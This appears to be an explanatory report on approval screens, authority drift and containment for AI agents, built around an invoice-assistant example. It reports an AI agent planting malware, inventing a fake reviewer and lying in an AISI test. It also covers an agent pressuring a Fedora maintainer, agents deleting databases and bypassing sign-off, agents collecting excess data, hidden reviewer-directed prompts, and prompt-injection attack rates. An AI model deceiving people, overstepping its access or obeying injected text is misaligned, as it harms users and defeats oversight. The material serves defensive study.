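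The team tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's stated rule. The third and fourth screens contained the same facts, but the fourth combined them into a statement of what the action would do, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
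|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment for other factors, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with this arrangement than with the screen that only gave the facts, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Where the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, each screen led to 7 wrong approvals out of 30.

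The fourth screen gave better information, but it took twice as long as the first, and people refused slightly more harmless actions. Reviewers who expect half of all requests to be bad are unusually alert. A clerk who sees one false invoice in a thousand might stop reading even an excellent screen, so a company should save the long version for decisions important enough to justify a 33-second review.

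Hossain and colleagues warn that a summary of consequences is one more thing the reviewer has to trust, and that a wrong summary may persuade people more than a confusing log would. They therefore link each statement in the summary to the recorded events behind it. For the invoice assistant, a useful screen might read "This pays an account added yesterday because of an email". Ordinary software should write that sentence from the company's records, because if the assistant writes it, a thief who has deceived the assistant also controls what the clerk reads.

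### Pressure on maintainers

Much software is open source, meaning that anyone may read the code and propose changes. A maintainer decides which changes to accept. Many maintainers are volunteers, and an attacker who gets one to accept a harmful change can reach everyone who installs the software. This makes maintainers a good test of how reviewers cope with people who try to manipulate them.

XZ Utils is a set of file-compression programs included in nearly every version of the Linux operating system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. During 2022 other accounts with little history complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Jia Tan was the natural choice, and by 2023 was publishing official releases.

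In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands through the program that administrators use to log in remotely. Part of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged release, but not in the public code that other developers would normally read. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few machines in everyday use.

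For more than two years, most of Jia Tan's contributions were real improvements, and a reviewer would have been right to accept them. The approval that mattered most was Collin's decision to trust Jia Tan with releases, which he made on a long record of good work and under pressure from what looked like several impatient users. Reading each change more carefully would not have helped much with that decision.

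The attempt that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in August 2026 took days instead of years, and an AI agent carried it out. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute was testing how well models could attack a simulated network. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the model companies' misuse filters. Across 122 runs, it found 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

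In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that a public project called myNetwork was connected to its task. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the developer's email address used a domain that the agent had seen in the test. The agent proposed a change to myNetwork that contained a hidden program for installing malware. It also sent the developer deceptive emails and hid an instruction to AI coding tools in a bug report for another of the developer's projects.

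Sinan Can Demir, a student looking for projects for his CV, found the malware and posted a public warning. The agent edited the change to make it look harmless and denied everything. It then created a second account, supposedly belonging to a German engineer called Lena Brandt, and used it to say that she had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent planned to delay Brandt's comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent then used the first account to thank Brandt for her independent verification.

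Demir, a stranger who was looking for work experience, told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone" (Carrier Management, 2026). He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude for a second opinion, and stood by his warning. The maintainer agreed and refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but noted that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

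AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is outside a test, or whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of AI going rogue obscures the human decisions involved: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks" (quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*). When modelling threats to reviewers, the agent's motives matter less than what it managed to do. It invented a second witness with almost no effort, and a human attacker could deliberately give an agent the same goal.

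Reviewers may also give in to persistence. In May 2026 an AI agent using a contributor's account submitted an incorrect fix to the installer for Fedora, a version of Linux. When the maintainer objected, the agent kept replying with new justifications until the maintainer gave in, as It's FOSS reports. The team later reversed the change, but two related changes had already gone out in a release. A Fedora tester described the agent as "overwhelming the maintainer into merging the fix", according to Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns*. The account's owner said somebody had stolen his credentials.

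The Fedora fix was wrong, though nobody has shown that it was meant to do harm. The maintainer had seen a problem with it, but being right was not enough, because each objection took time to write and the agent could answer it at once. A project can protect its maintainers by letting them close a discussion without having to win the argument. Similarly, the accounts office could let its clerk end a call with an insistent supplier and pass the matter to a manager.

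### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer does not get tired, but it can misjudge what it reads, some of which an attacker may have written. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check in Claude Code missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. This miss rate may be a better guide to everyday failures than the 89% success rate in the later experiment, which used clearly dangerous commands and a newer version of the check.

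In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the check might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A check on the invoice assistant could make the same mistake by treating the clerk's approval of one payment to a supplier as consent to the next.

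Anthropic tries to limit what can mislead its automated check by giving it only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The check doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so the agent can't argue for approval, and an instruction hidden in a web page doesn't reach the check directly. The check also performed better on overreaching actions without this material. However, it can't always identify where a detail came from. If a proposed payment contains an account number, such a check couldn't identify whether the number came from the supplier records or from that morning's email. Ordinary software would have to make that comparison.

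Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to look for remaining weaknesses by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared some successful attacks and kept others back. Anthropic then gave the check more information about its surroundings, such as whether a destination for code is public or private. The withheld attacks are better evidence of improvement, because a company can always fix the examples it has been shown. On those attacks, the improved check caught about half of the ones the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

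The check has a 7% miss rate, so an attacker who made three attempts would get through about 20% of the time if the attempts were independent. After the check blocks three actions in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, but Anthropic's own testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven. Anthropic warns that the 7% applies to deliberately hostile attacks, not ordinary use, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

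Some automated reviewers have to read what the attacker wrote, because their task is to judge that text. In July 2025 readers discovered that several research manuscripts contained instructions, hidden in white text or tiny type, for any AI system that a peer reviewer might use. Zhicheng Lin's commentary *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counts 18 such papers. Some of the instructions demanded a positive review, and others set out a detailed framework for one. The count covers attempts and does not show how many reviews changed as a result.

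One author defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. An honest trap could have asked for a harmless odd phrase in the review, which would reveal the use of AI without improving the paper's chances of acceptance.

Conferences responded mainly with rules. The International Conference on Machine Learning declared in 2025 that hiding an instruction to get a favourable review from a language model is scientific misconduct. It added that its ban on using such models to write reviews did not excuse the attempt. The International Conference on Learning Representations decided for its 2026 meeting to treat a successful attempt as collusion, holding the author responsible for requesting the positive review and the reviewer responsible for submitting it.

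These rules work on people with reputations and careers to protect, but they would not deter a thief who puts white text in an invoice. A company could compare the text that its software extracts from a document with what a person would see on the page. This would expose text hidden by colour or size, but not a misleading claim in visible text. Attackers can mislead AI code reviewers too, so a favourable verdict from one should not count as independent evidence of safety.

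### Checking facts through a separate channel

A check is separate only if the person asking for approval has no control over the answer. Demir and Freund both got their decisive evidence from a source the attacker had not arranged. Demir ran the code instead of continuing to argue with two accounts about what it did, and Freund measured how long a login took. Lena Brandt's review, by contrast, appeared to be a second source but came from the same source as the first.

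It can be hard to tell how far an attacker's control extends. Developers who read the public code of XZ Utils were not looking at the package that people installed, which Jia Tan controlled. Building the program from the public code and comparing the result with the official release might have revealed the difference, but it would not have exposed malicious code that was in both.

Software can do some of this checking before anyone sees a request. The monitor behind Hossain and colleagues' approval screens takes its facts from a record of what the agent did, not from the agent's description. The team also tested the monitor as an automatic barrier, with no human reviewer, on two small open-weight models that faced 120 attacks each. The barrier cut the number of successful attacks from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other, but each model completed 4 fewer of its 120 legitimate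 tasks. The barrier also depends on the quality of the record. When part of the record was missing, the monitor's detection rate for violations spread over several steps fell from 86% to 64%.

A clerk can confirm a change of bank details through a separate channel by calling the telephone number in the original contract. The call also protects against mistakes by a tired clerk if the payment screen asks for something only the call can supply, such as the name of the person who confirmed the change. A clerk can click "approve" without thinking, but can't fill in that box without calling or lying. The company should require the call even when a payment is said to be urgent, since a thief would also say that.

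No controlled trial in this field has yet measured how much such calls help, and the cases of Demir and Freund are successes that became public. A call also checks only what the clerk asks about. It can confirm that an account belongs to the supplier, but a dishonest supplier will confirm its own account. The clerk has to ask the warehouse to find out whether the goods on the invoice arrived.

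## How does a deployed system come to hold more authority than anyone decided to give it?

A reviewer can refuse only the actions that a system sends for review. The share of actions it sends can shrink over the months as people save approvals or connect new tools. Each change may be sensible, but nobody may have considered what the changes allow together.

### Permission and authority

Work on capabilities, the tokens Hardy proposed as a remedy for confused deputies, also drew a clear distinction between permission and authority. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* defines a program's permissions as what it may do to the things it can reach directly, and its authority as every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs.

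In their example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies, he has authority to read the file, although a list of his permissions would not show it. His authority depends partly on settings that let Alice read the file and send him messages. It also depends on Alice's behaviour, which can change without anyone editing a setting.

This makes authority hard to calculate. An analyst can work out an outer limit from the permissions alone by assuming that every program passes on everything it can. The analyst can then answer "could Bob ever read this?" with either a reliable "no" or a "maybe", and needs to know how the programs behave to narrow the "maybe". *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions with separate bounds for current and eventual authority. The eventual bound matters more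 for a system that will run for years.

Miller and Shapiro also point out that "least privilege" could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. They compare two ways to copy a file on a Unix computer. With the command `cp`, the user types two file names, and the program must be able to open any file the user might name. With `cat`, the user's command line can open the two files first and hand them over, so the program needs access to nothing else. The result is the same copy. (Ordinary systems give `cat` all of the user's access anyway, but it could do this job without it.)

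### Creep, drift and escalation

Security writers use several similar terms for a system that can do too much.

| Term | What happens | Example from the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege creep | Permissions pile up because people grant them and never remove them | The assistant can still read a tax archive long after the tax project ended |
| Authority drift | What the system can cause changes, with or without a new permission, and nobody decides on the total | The number of known suppliers triples, so the small-payment rule covers three times as many accounts |
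| Semantic privilege escalation | The system takes several permitted steps whose combined effect goes beyond what anyone meant to permit | The assistant edits a supplier's account number and then proposes a small payment to that supplier |

The definition of semantic privilege escalation comes from Chu. Software that checks one action at a time cannot detect it, because each action passes the check. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of how users authorise agents' tools, gives the example of an agent that reads sensitive data, compresses it and sends it out with a general-purpose network tool. Drift concerns what a system could do, whereas escalation is something it does on a particular occasion, often in a way that drift has made possible.

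Agents sometimes go beyond a request even when no attacker is involved. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks. The paper uses "authorization drift" to mean overstepping during a task, not growth in what a system can do. Each task had a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that went beyond the request. In one, an agent had to draft a follow-up email from a contact record it already had, but it could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox.

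The six models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting more data than they needed. Overstepping was rarely necessary, since for 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without it. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs, but it completed just 27% of the tasks, so its low rate is weak evidence of restraint.

Cao and colleagues call this a stress test, and they kept only tasks in which an agent had already tried the shortcut in trial runs. The figures therefore don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work, but they do suggest that a company should not rely on a capable agent to avoid using access it doesn't need.

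### Seven routes to more authority

Standing approvals are the best-measured way that systems gain this authority. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how coding agents store a user's approvals and match them to later actions. It then calculates how many actions that originally needed approval would run without asking the user after a series of harmless tasks.

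| Product | What a saved approval covers | Share running unasked after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | Any use of the same tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | Any command that runs the same program | 84% |
| Codex | Commands that begin with the same words | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after one task, and Gemini CLI went from 12% after one task to 44% after two. A user who clicks the same button in two products may therefore be granting them very different amounts of authority.

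Users also write broad approvals themselves. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026, which lets matching commands run without a request for approval. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so permission to run Python is in practice permission to do almost anything. These percentages appear to be shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

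The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic has since begun moving customers to its automated check, so the trend may not have continued. Most of this growth can happen without an attacker, but an attacker who can influence harmless-looking tasks may be able to speed it up.

An agent that inherits its user's credentials can do everything the user can do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project, but the token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach.

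A user's years of trouble-free access are poor evidence that an agent will use the same access safely, as Shajari (2026) explains in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. An employee with permission to do something may still hold back because it looks wrong, needs a second opinion or could get them fired. Companies set people's permissions with these restraints already in place, but an agent does not have them.

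*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an outage at Amazon in December 2025, based on press reports. Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working on a bug with an engineer's elevated access. Changes to live systems normally needed two people to sign off, but the inherited access let the agent bypass this requirement. It deleted and rebuilt the environment, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. No attacker was involved. When attackers do exploit inherited credentials, they typically use access that the company has already handed over.

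Tokens that nobody revokes keep working after their purpose has ended, and many granted too much access from the start. Wang and colleagues describe a token that the company PocketOS used to manage web domains, but which could also delete live data. In about nine seconds, a coding agent on a routine task used it to delete the company's main database and the backups stored with it. Attackers exploit such tokens too, as the thieves did in the Salesloft Drift case.

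Revoking a system's access to data may not stop it from using that data. Microsoft Copilot kept returning material from more than 20,000 GitHub projects after their owners had made them private or deleted them, because it drew on stored copies.

Each new tool adds more authority than it appears to, because the system can combine it with every tool it already has. Ten tools make 45 possible pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. The person who approves the eleventh tool usually reviews only that tool. Here, too, an attacker normally exploits growth in authority that staff have caused.

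When a tool changes after approval, an attacker may well be the cause. In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs warned that whoever runs a tool could alter its description after the user had approved it. The model reads that description as part of its input, so the new text can carry instructions, while the saved approval still matches the tool's name. Software can store a fingerprint of the approved description and ask for approval again if it changes. This doesn't help if only the code behind the description changes, which a user cannot see when the tool runs on somebody else's server. Honest developers also update their tools, so a change doesn't prove an attack.

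Delegation between agents can spread authority to systems that the user never considered. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the term "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations, where it means the range of requests that somebody carries out without question. In a chain of agents, each may pass on a request that breaks none of its own rules, and nobody compares the result with what the user wanted. An attacker can exploit an existing chain, or make authority grow by getting one agent to hand work to a more powerful one.

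*Conflux* (2026) proposes that an action escalates privilege if anyone who influenced it lacked the right to take it. If this test is taken literally, every payment the invoice assistant proposes would fail, because the supplier's invoice influences it and suppliers have no right to make the company pay. To use the test, the company would first have to write down what a supplier may cause, perhaps a payment to the supplier's own confirmed account for goods that have arrived. Few companies have probably written such a rule, and it would be a good addition to the threat model.

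Lastly, a system can gain authority when staff stop checking its proposals. Authority depends on behaviour, as Miller and Shapiro's example shows, and a clerk who approves everything passes on the assistant's proposals just as Alice passes on the file. This can happen even though no setting has changed and the diagram still shows a clerk between the assistant and the money. Approval fatigue can cause it without an attacker, but an attacker can also cause it deliberately.

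### How common is it?

Wang and colleagues analysed 695 publicly reported failures involving AI agents, which they define broadly to include chatbots and voice assistants. They classified 44 of them, about 6%, as cases where authority that people delegated for one purpose later extended to others, and 261 as cases where an agent went beyond the current task. A case could belong to more than one category.

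These counts cover incidents that reached the press, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating them as rates. Slow growth in authority is probably under-reported, because incident reports describe the failure but seldom the months of small changes before it.

A survey by Ding and colleagues found that researchers have paid more attention to how agents store and recall information than to how to govern it. The survey counts permissions and credentials among the things an agent keeps between tasks, and warns that a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant it to expire.

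Companies are handing more decisions to AI. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Although 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. About a quarter had found an agent starting an action that nobody had approved.

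Many of the companies in the 70% figure presumably chose to give their agents more freedom, so that figure does not measure drift directly. The 49% figure is more worrying, because a company that cannot list what its agents have done will struggle to notice when they begin doing something new. When asked for their two main controls, about a quarter of respondents chose defining what an agent may do, making it the least common choice.

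### Five reasonable changes to the invoice assistant

In January the invoice assistant can read the supplier records but not edit them. The small-payment rule covers payments of up to £200 to known suppliers, except those whose bank details have changed in the past 90 days. As a further safeguard, the payment system holds the first payment to any new account until the clerk has telephoned the supplier. Over the next five months, the company makes these changes:

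| Month | Change and reason | Who decides | What the assistant can now cause without a person's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The assistant gets permission to edit supplier records so that it can correct addresses. The software has only one permission for the whole record, bank details included. | Office manager | Nothing new, because the clerk approves each edit |
| March | After approving 150 address corrections, the clerk selects "don't ask again". | Clerk | Changes to any supplier's name or bank details |
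| April | The limit for small payments rises to £2,000, because most of the invoices waiting for approval are below that. | Finance director | Larger payments, but only to accounts that have not changed recently |
| May | Two banks merge and dozens of suppliers get new account numbers. To clear the backlog, the company drops the 90-day exception. | Accounts manager | Payments to a changed account, once the clerk has made the first telephone call |
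| June | A bank service that compares the account holder's name with the supplier record replaces the telephone call. | Treasurer | Payments of up to £2,000 to an account that no person has checked |

In July a thief writes to say that a supplier has changed its name and its bank. The assistant updates the record. An invoice for £1,900 follows, and the small-payment rule lets it through. The bank's check compares the name on the thief's account with the name the assistant entered, and they match.

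The assistant or the payment system had permission to take each step, so this is semantic privilege escalation. The thief caused the payment but none of the five changes that made it possible. Everyone listed in the table would have refused if asked in January to let the assistant pay £2,000 to an unchecked account. Nobody asked, because in June the treasurer was choosing between a telephone call and a quicker check.

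Only February's change altered the assistant's own permissions. The other four altered the approvals, rules and checks around it. An auditor who reviewed the assistant's permissions in July would find one new entry, "edit supplier records", with a good reason beside it. Undoing any of the changes except April's would put a person back in the process, while undoing April's would only limit each loss to £200.

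### Expiry, ceilings, records and reviews

Authority granted for a limited time ends unless somebody renews it. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with a small baseline of authority and borrow more temporarily. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills gradually, and more powerful access uses more of it. Borrowing also uses more of the budget as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to act on the outside world.

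The price is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session would have reached if the access were granted. When the combination has three properties, reaching one multiplies the price by 1.5 and reaching two multiplies it by 3. The system refuses access that would add the third. A property still counts after the agent gives the access back, because whatever the agent has read remains in its input. The scheme is a proposal, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well it would work.

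In the ledger, an expiry date would have ended the clerk's "don't ask again" after perhaps a month. The clerk would probably have renewed it, since nothing had gone wrong. The changes from April to June were company rules, not grants to the assistant, so an expiry date on the assistant's permissions would not have affected them.

The strictest form of expiry ends each approval with its task. Zhang and colleagues compared this with longer-lasting approvals by testing injected instructions after 64 harmless tasks. When each approval covered a whole tool, the attack succeeded without the system asking the user for approval again in 11% to 35% of cases on four of the six models, and almost never on the other two. For those four models, limiting approvals to the exact resource cut the rate to 1% to 4%, and tying approvals to the task cut it to zero. But Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as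 stopped once the system asked the user, and users often say yes.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that the user, when granting authority, set a ceiling that nothing the system does can raise. If *B* is the set of effects within the ceiling and *P* is the set the system proposes to have available, the system gets only *P* ∩ *B*, the effects in both sets. Its authority can shrink freely and can grow on evidence of good performance, but it can't extend beyond *B* without a new grant from the user.

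Zhang and Zhang prove that the ceiling holds however the agent changes, provided that a separate monitor checks every protected action, judges its effects correctly and is beyond the agent's control. They also require that any authority passed to other agents stays under the ceiling. Much of the difficulty lies in meeting those conditions. The proof does not establish whether an action inside the ceiling is what the user wanted.

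The ceiling's effect depends heavily on how the company words it. "The assistant may edit records and propose payments" would have stopped nothing after February, while "No money goes to an account that a person has not confirmed" would have blocked the July payment, whichever changes came before it. To write the second kind of limit, somebody has to think of the harmful effect in advance, and the payment system has to enforce it.

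Zhang and Zhang add a second safeguard, a list of the changes that leave a grant in force. Any other change, such as a new tool, a different model or a move from drafting messages to sending them, suspends the grant even if the next action would fall under the ceiling. This would catch growth in authority that the people who set the ceiling had not foreseen, but if the list is too short, suspensions would keep interrupting the work.

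Versioned records make changes visible. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) list an agent's tools, credentials, memory, approval requirements and logging in a file that software can compare between releases. They altered the files for 13 open-source agents in 33 ways, for example by adding a tool or removing an approval requirement, and their program identified the type of change every time. This shows that the comparison works once a change is in the file, but not whether staff would record the change. Three of the five changes in the ledger were to the company's payment rules and checks, so a useful record has to include every system that acts on the agent's output.

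A version number can also stop old approvals from taking effect. In Shajari's example, a system approves a trading order under version 41 of an agent's authority and queues it. Before the order goes out, the agent's limit falls and the version becomes 42, so the last checkpoint rejects the order. Shajari's tests used a simulated broker.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) suggests using logs to flag an agent whose range of actions grows with no new grant of permission on record, for example when an agent that has only read files first shares one. This can reveal growth in authority that nobody recorded. But it detects authority only when the agent uses it, so it would not flag the invoice assistant until the day of the theft.

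Periodic review needs no special software and can cover the whole system, but people postpone it. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes" (quoted by Zorz). With quarterly reviews, a dangerous combination can also go unnoticed for up to three months.

What a reviewer asks matters as much as how often they review. A reviewer who asks which permissions the assistant has will find only the one harmless-looking entry from February. It is better to trace every path from an outsider's email to money leaving the company, and ask where on each path a person decides. A small office probably gets the best value from this kind of review, followed by a limit on the worst effects it finds. The limit applies between reviews, even if nobody notices the next change.

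### Do tighter permissions make review worse?

The main objection to tight permissions is that they produce more requests, and people who answer many requests review them badly. Zhang and colleagues' figures show that, with narrow approvals, Codex and OpenCode would still request approval after 64 tasks for nearly nine in ten of the actions that had needed it at the start. Parkinson and colleagues warn that users who face such requests are likely to approve broad increases in permissions to get on with their work. A tight policy could therefore lead to wider permissions than a moderate one.

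*The Structure of Authority* says that only when somebody makes a request "can we determine how much authority is adequate". An administrator who sets permissions in advance therefore has to allow for everything a program might be asked to do.

The objection is strong where tightening means asking a person more often, but some kinds of tightening add no requests. One is removing unused access, which seems to be common. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts, human and automated, used only 1% of their permissions. A ceiling can also block actions that exceed it without asking a person.

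Another approach is to let software answer the requests. Claude Code's automated check suspends allow-rules broad enough to run any program, because commands that matched them would otherwise skip the check. The rules stay in the user's settings, however, and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, so someone still has to delete them to remove the authority they grant.

Agents could also ask for less authority. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Showing agents the price of each option might reduce this, but nobody has yet demonstrated that they would respond reliably.

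The `cat` example suggests a way to avoid many requests. By naming two files, the user both gives the instruction and grants the access it needs, so no separate request is necessary. Similarly, when the clerk opens an invoice, ordinary software could give the assistant access to only that supplier's record. A real change of bank details would still need a person's attention. In most months, such changes are rare enough that the clerk could check each one by telephone, and in a month like May the company could hire help instead of dropping the check.

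## Can a system be designed so that a deceived model does little harm?

Developers can protect the invoice assistant from a malicious invoice in two ways. They can make the model harder to deceive, so that it ignores the thief's instruction. Or they can assume that some instruction will eventually succeed and build the surrounding software so that a deceived model can do little damage, an approach engineers call containment.

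### How hard are current models to deceive?

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing company, tried indirect prompt injection on coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic commissioned the test but did not have access to the attacks. In each of the 72 scenarios, a successful attack would have caused serious harm, such as leaking private data, stealing money or capturing a password. Trajectory Labs ran every scenario ten times, and Anthropic published the share of attempts that succeeded:

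| Model | No added safeguards | With the company's automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

At 720 attempts per model, OpenAI's check reduced the successes against GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42. The Claude average is equivalent to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so Anthropic's check had almost nothing to stop. The test is therefore better evidence about the Claude models than about Anthropic's check.

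Trajectory Labs used attacks tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison. The results therefore measure how well those attacks transfer to newer models. A real attacker would tune the wording on the model in use and try again after each failure. Ten runs of the same attack are also nearly repeats, so the effective sample size is nearer to 72 than to 720. With no successes in 72 independent scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 4%.

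The comparison between the companies needs some care too. Trajectory Labs connected every model to the browser through its own software, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of its check shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Attacks succeed more often when people can adapt them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. Every model failed in some cases, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in about half of the scenarios and on several model families.

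An attacker's chance of success also depends on the type of task and the number of attempts. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

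Newer models resist prompt injection much better. According to VentureBeat, 31.5% of attempts in a browser succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. A review of the later *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes a further improvement.

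In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05% when the attack came directly through chat, but 3.77% when it came through outside content (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 2026). The invoice assistant mostly faces attacks through outside content.

These figures go out of date quickly, so Gray Swan repeats its public contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, lists six rounds since late 2025. It also describes a three-week competition with large prizes for attacks on agent products as customers use them. That competition should be a harder test than a fixed set of old attacks.

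Bhattarai and Vu argue that training alone can never guarantee that a model won't be deceived, because an attacker can copy any wording or marker that the model has learned to trust. A computer's processor, by contrast, checks a permission stored separately from the contents of memory to determine which parts it may run as a program. But Bhattarai and Vu's theorem establishes only that the chance of deception is above zero, which would be true of a model that failed once in a billion attempts. Whether a given failure rate is acceptable depends on the number of attempts and the harm each failure does.

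### Sandboxes and one malicious invoice

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. The computer enforces these limits, so they still apply when the model has been deceived. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found limits on scope, a category that includes sandboxes, in 16 of 21 agent products.

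A sandbox does not check what passes through the channels it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email and can therefore be tricked into sending sensitive data in a plausible message. The invoice assistant has the same problem with payments, because it needs access to the payment system to do its job.

Suppose a thief writes to the assistant as it stood in July, when it could edit supplier records and the company paid invoices of up to £2,000 without review. The email carries the name of a real paper supplier and contains three tricks:

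- hidden text that tells the assistant to replace the account number in the supplier's record
- the thief's account number, printed on the invoice as the place to send the money
- a bill of £1,900 for paper that never arrived

Assume that the model believes all of it.

### Separating the planner from the reader

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the work between two models so that the one making decisions never sees the email. It builds on an earlier design by Willison. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

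1. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that sets out every step of the task.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a separate reading model, which has no tools. The reading model returns a value, such as an amount.
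4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. The tags carry over to anything it computes from that value.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

The hidden instruction fails at step 3. It may mislead the reading model, but that model can only return values, and the plan for paying an invoice contains no step that edits a record. Outside text can influence which of the plan's branches the program takes, but it can't add one.

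If the plan takes the account number from the supplier's record, the thief's number on the invoice has no effect. If the plan takes it from the invoice, the number is tagged as coming from an email, and a policy can block payment to it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an email address that the reading model extracts from untrusted text stays marked as untrusted.

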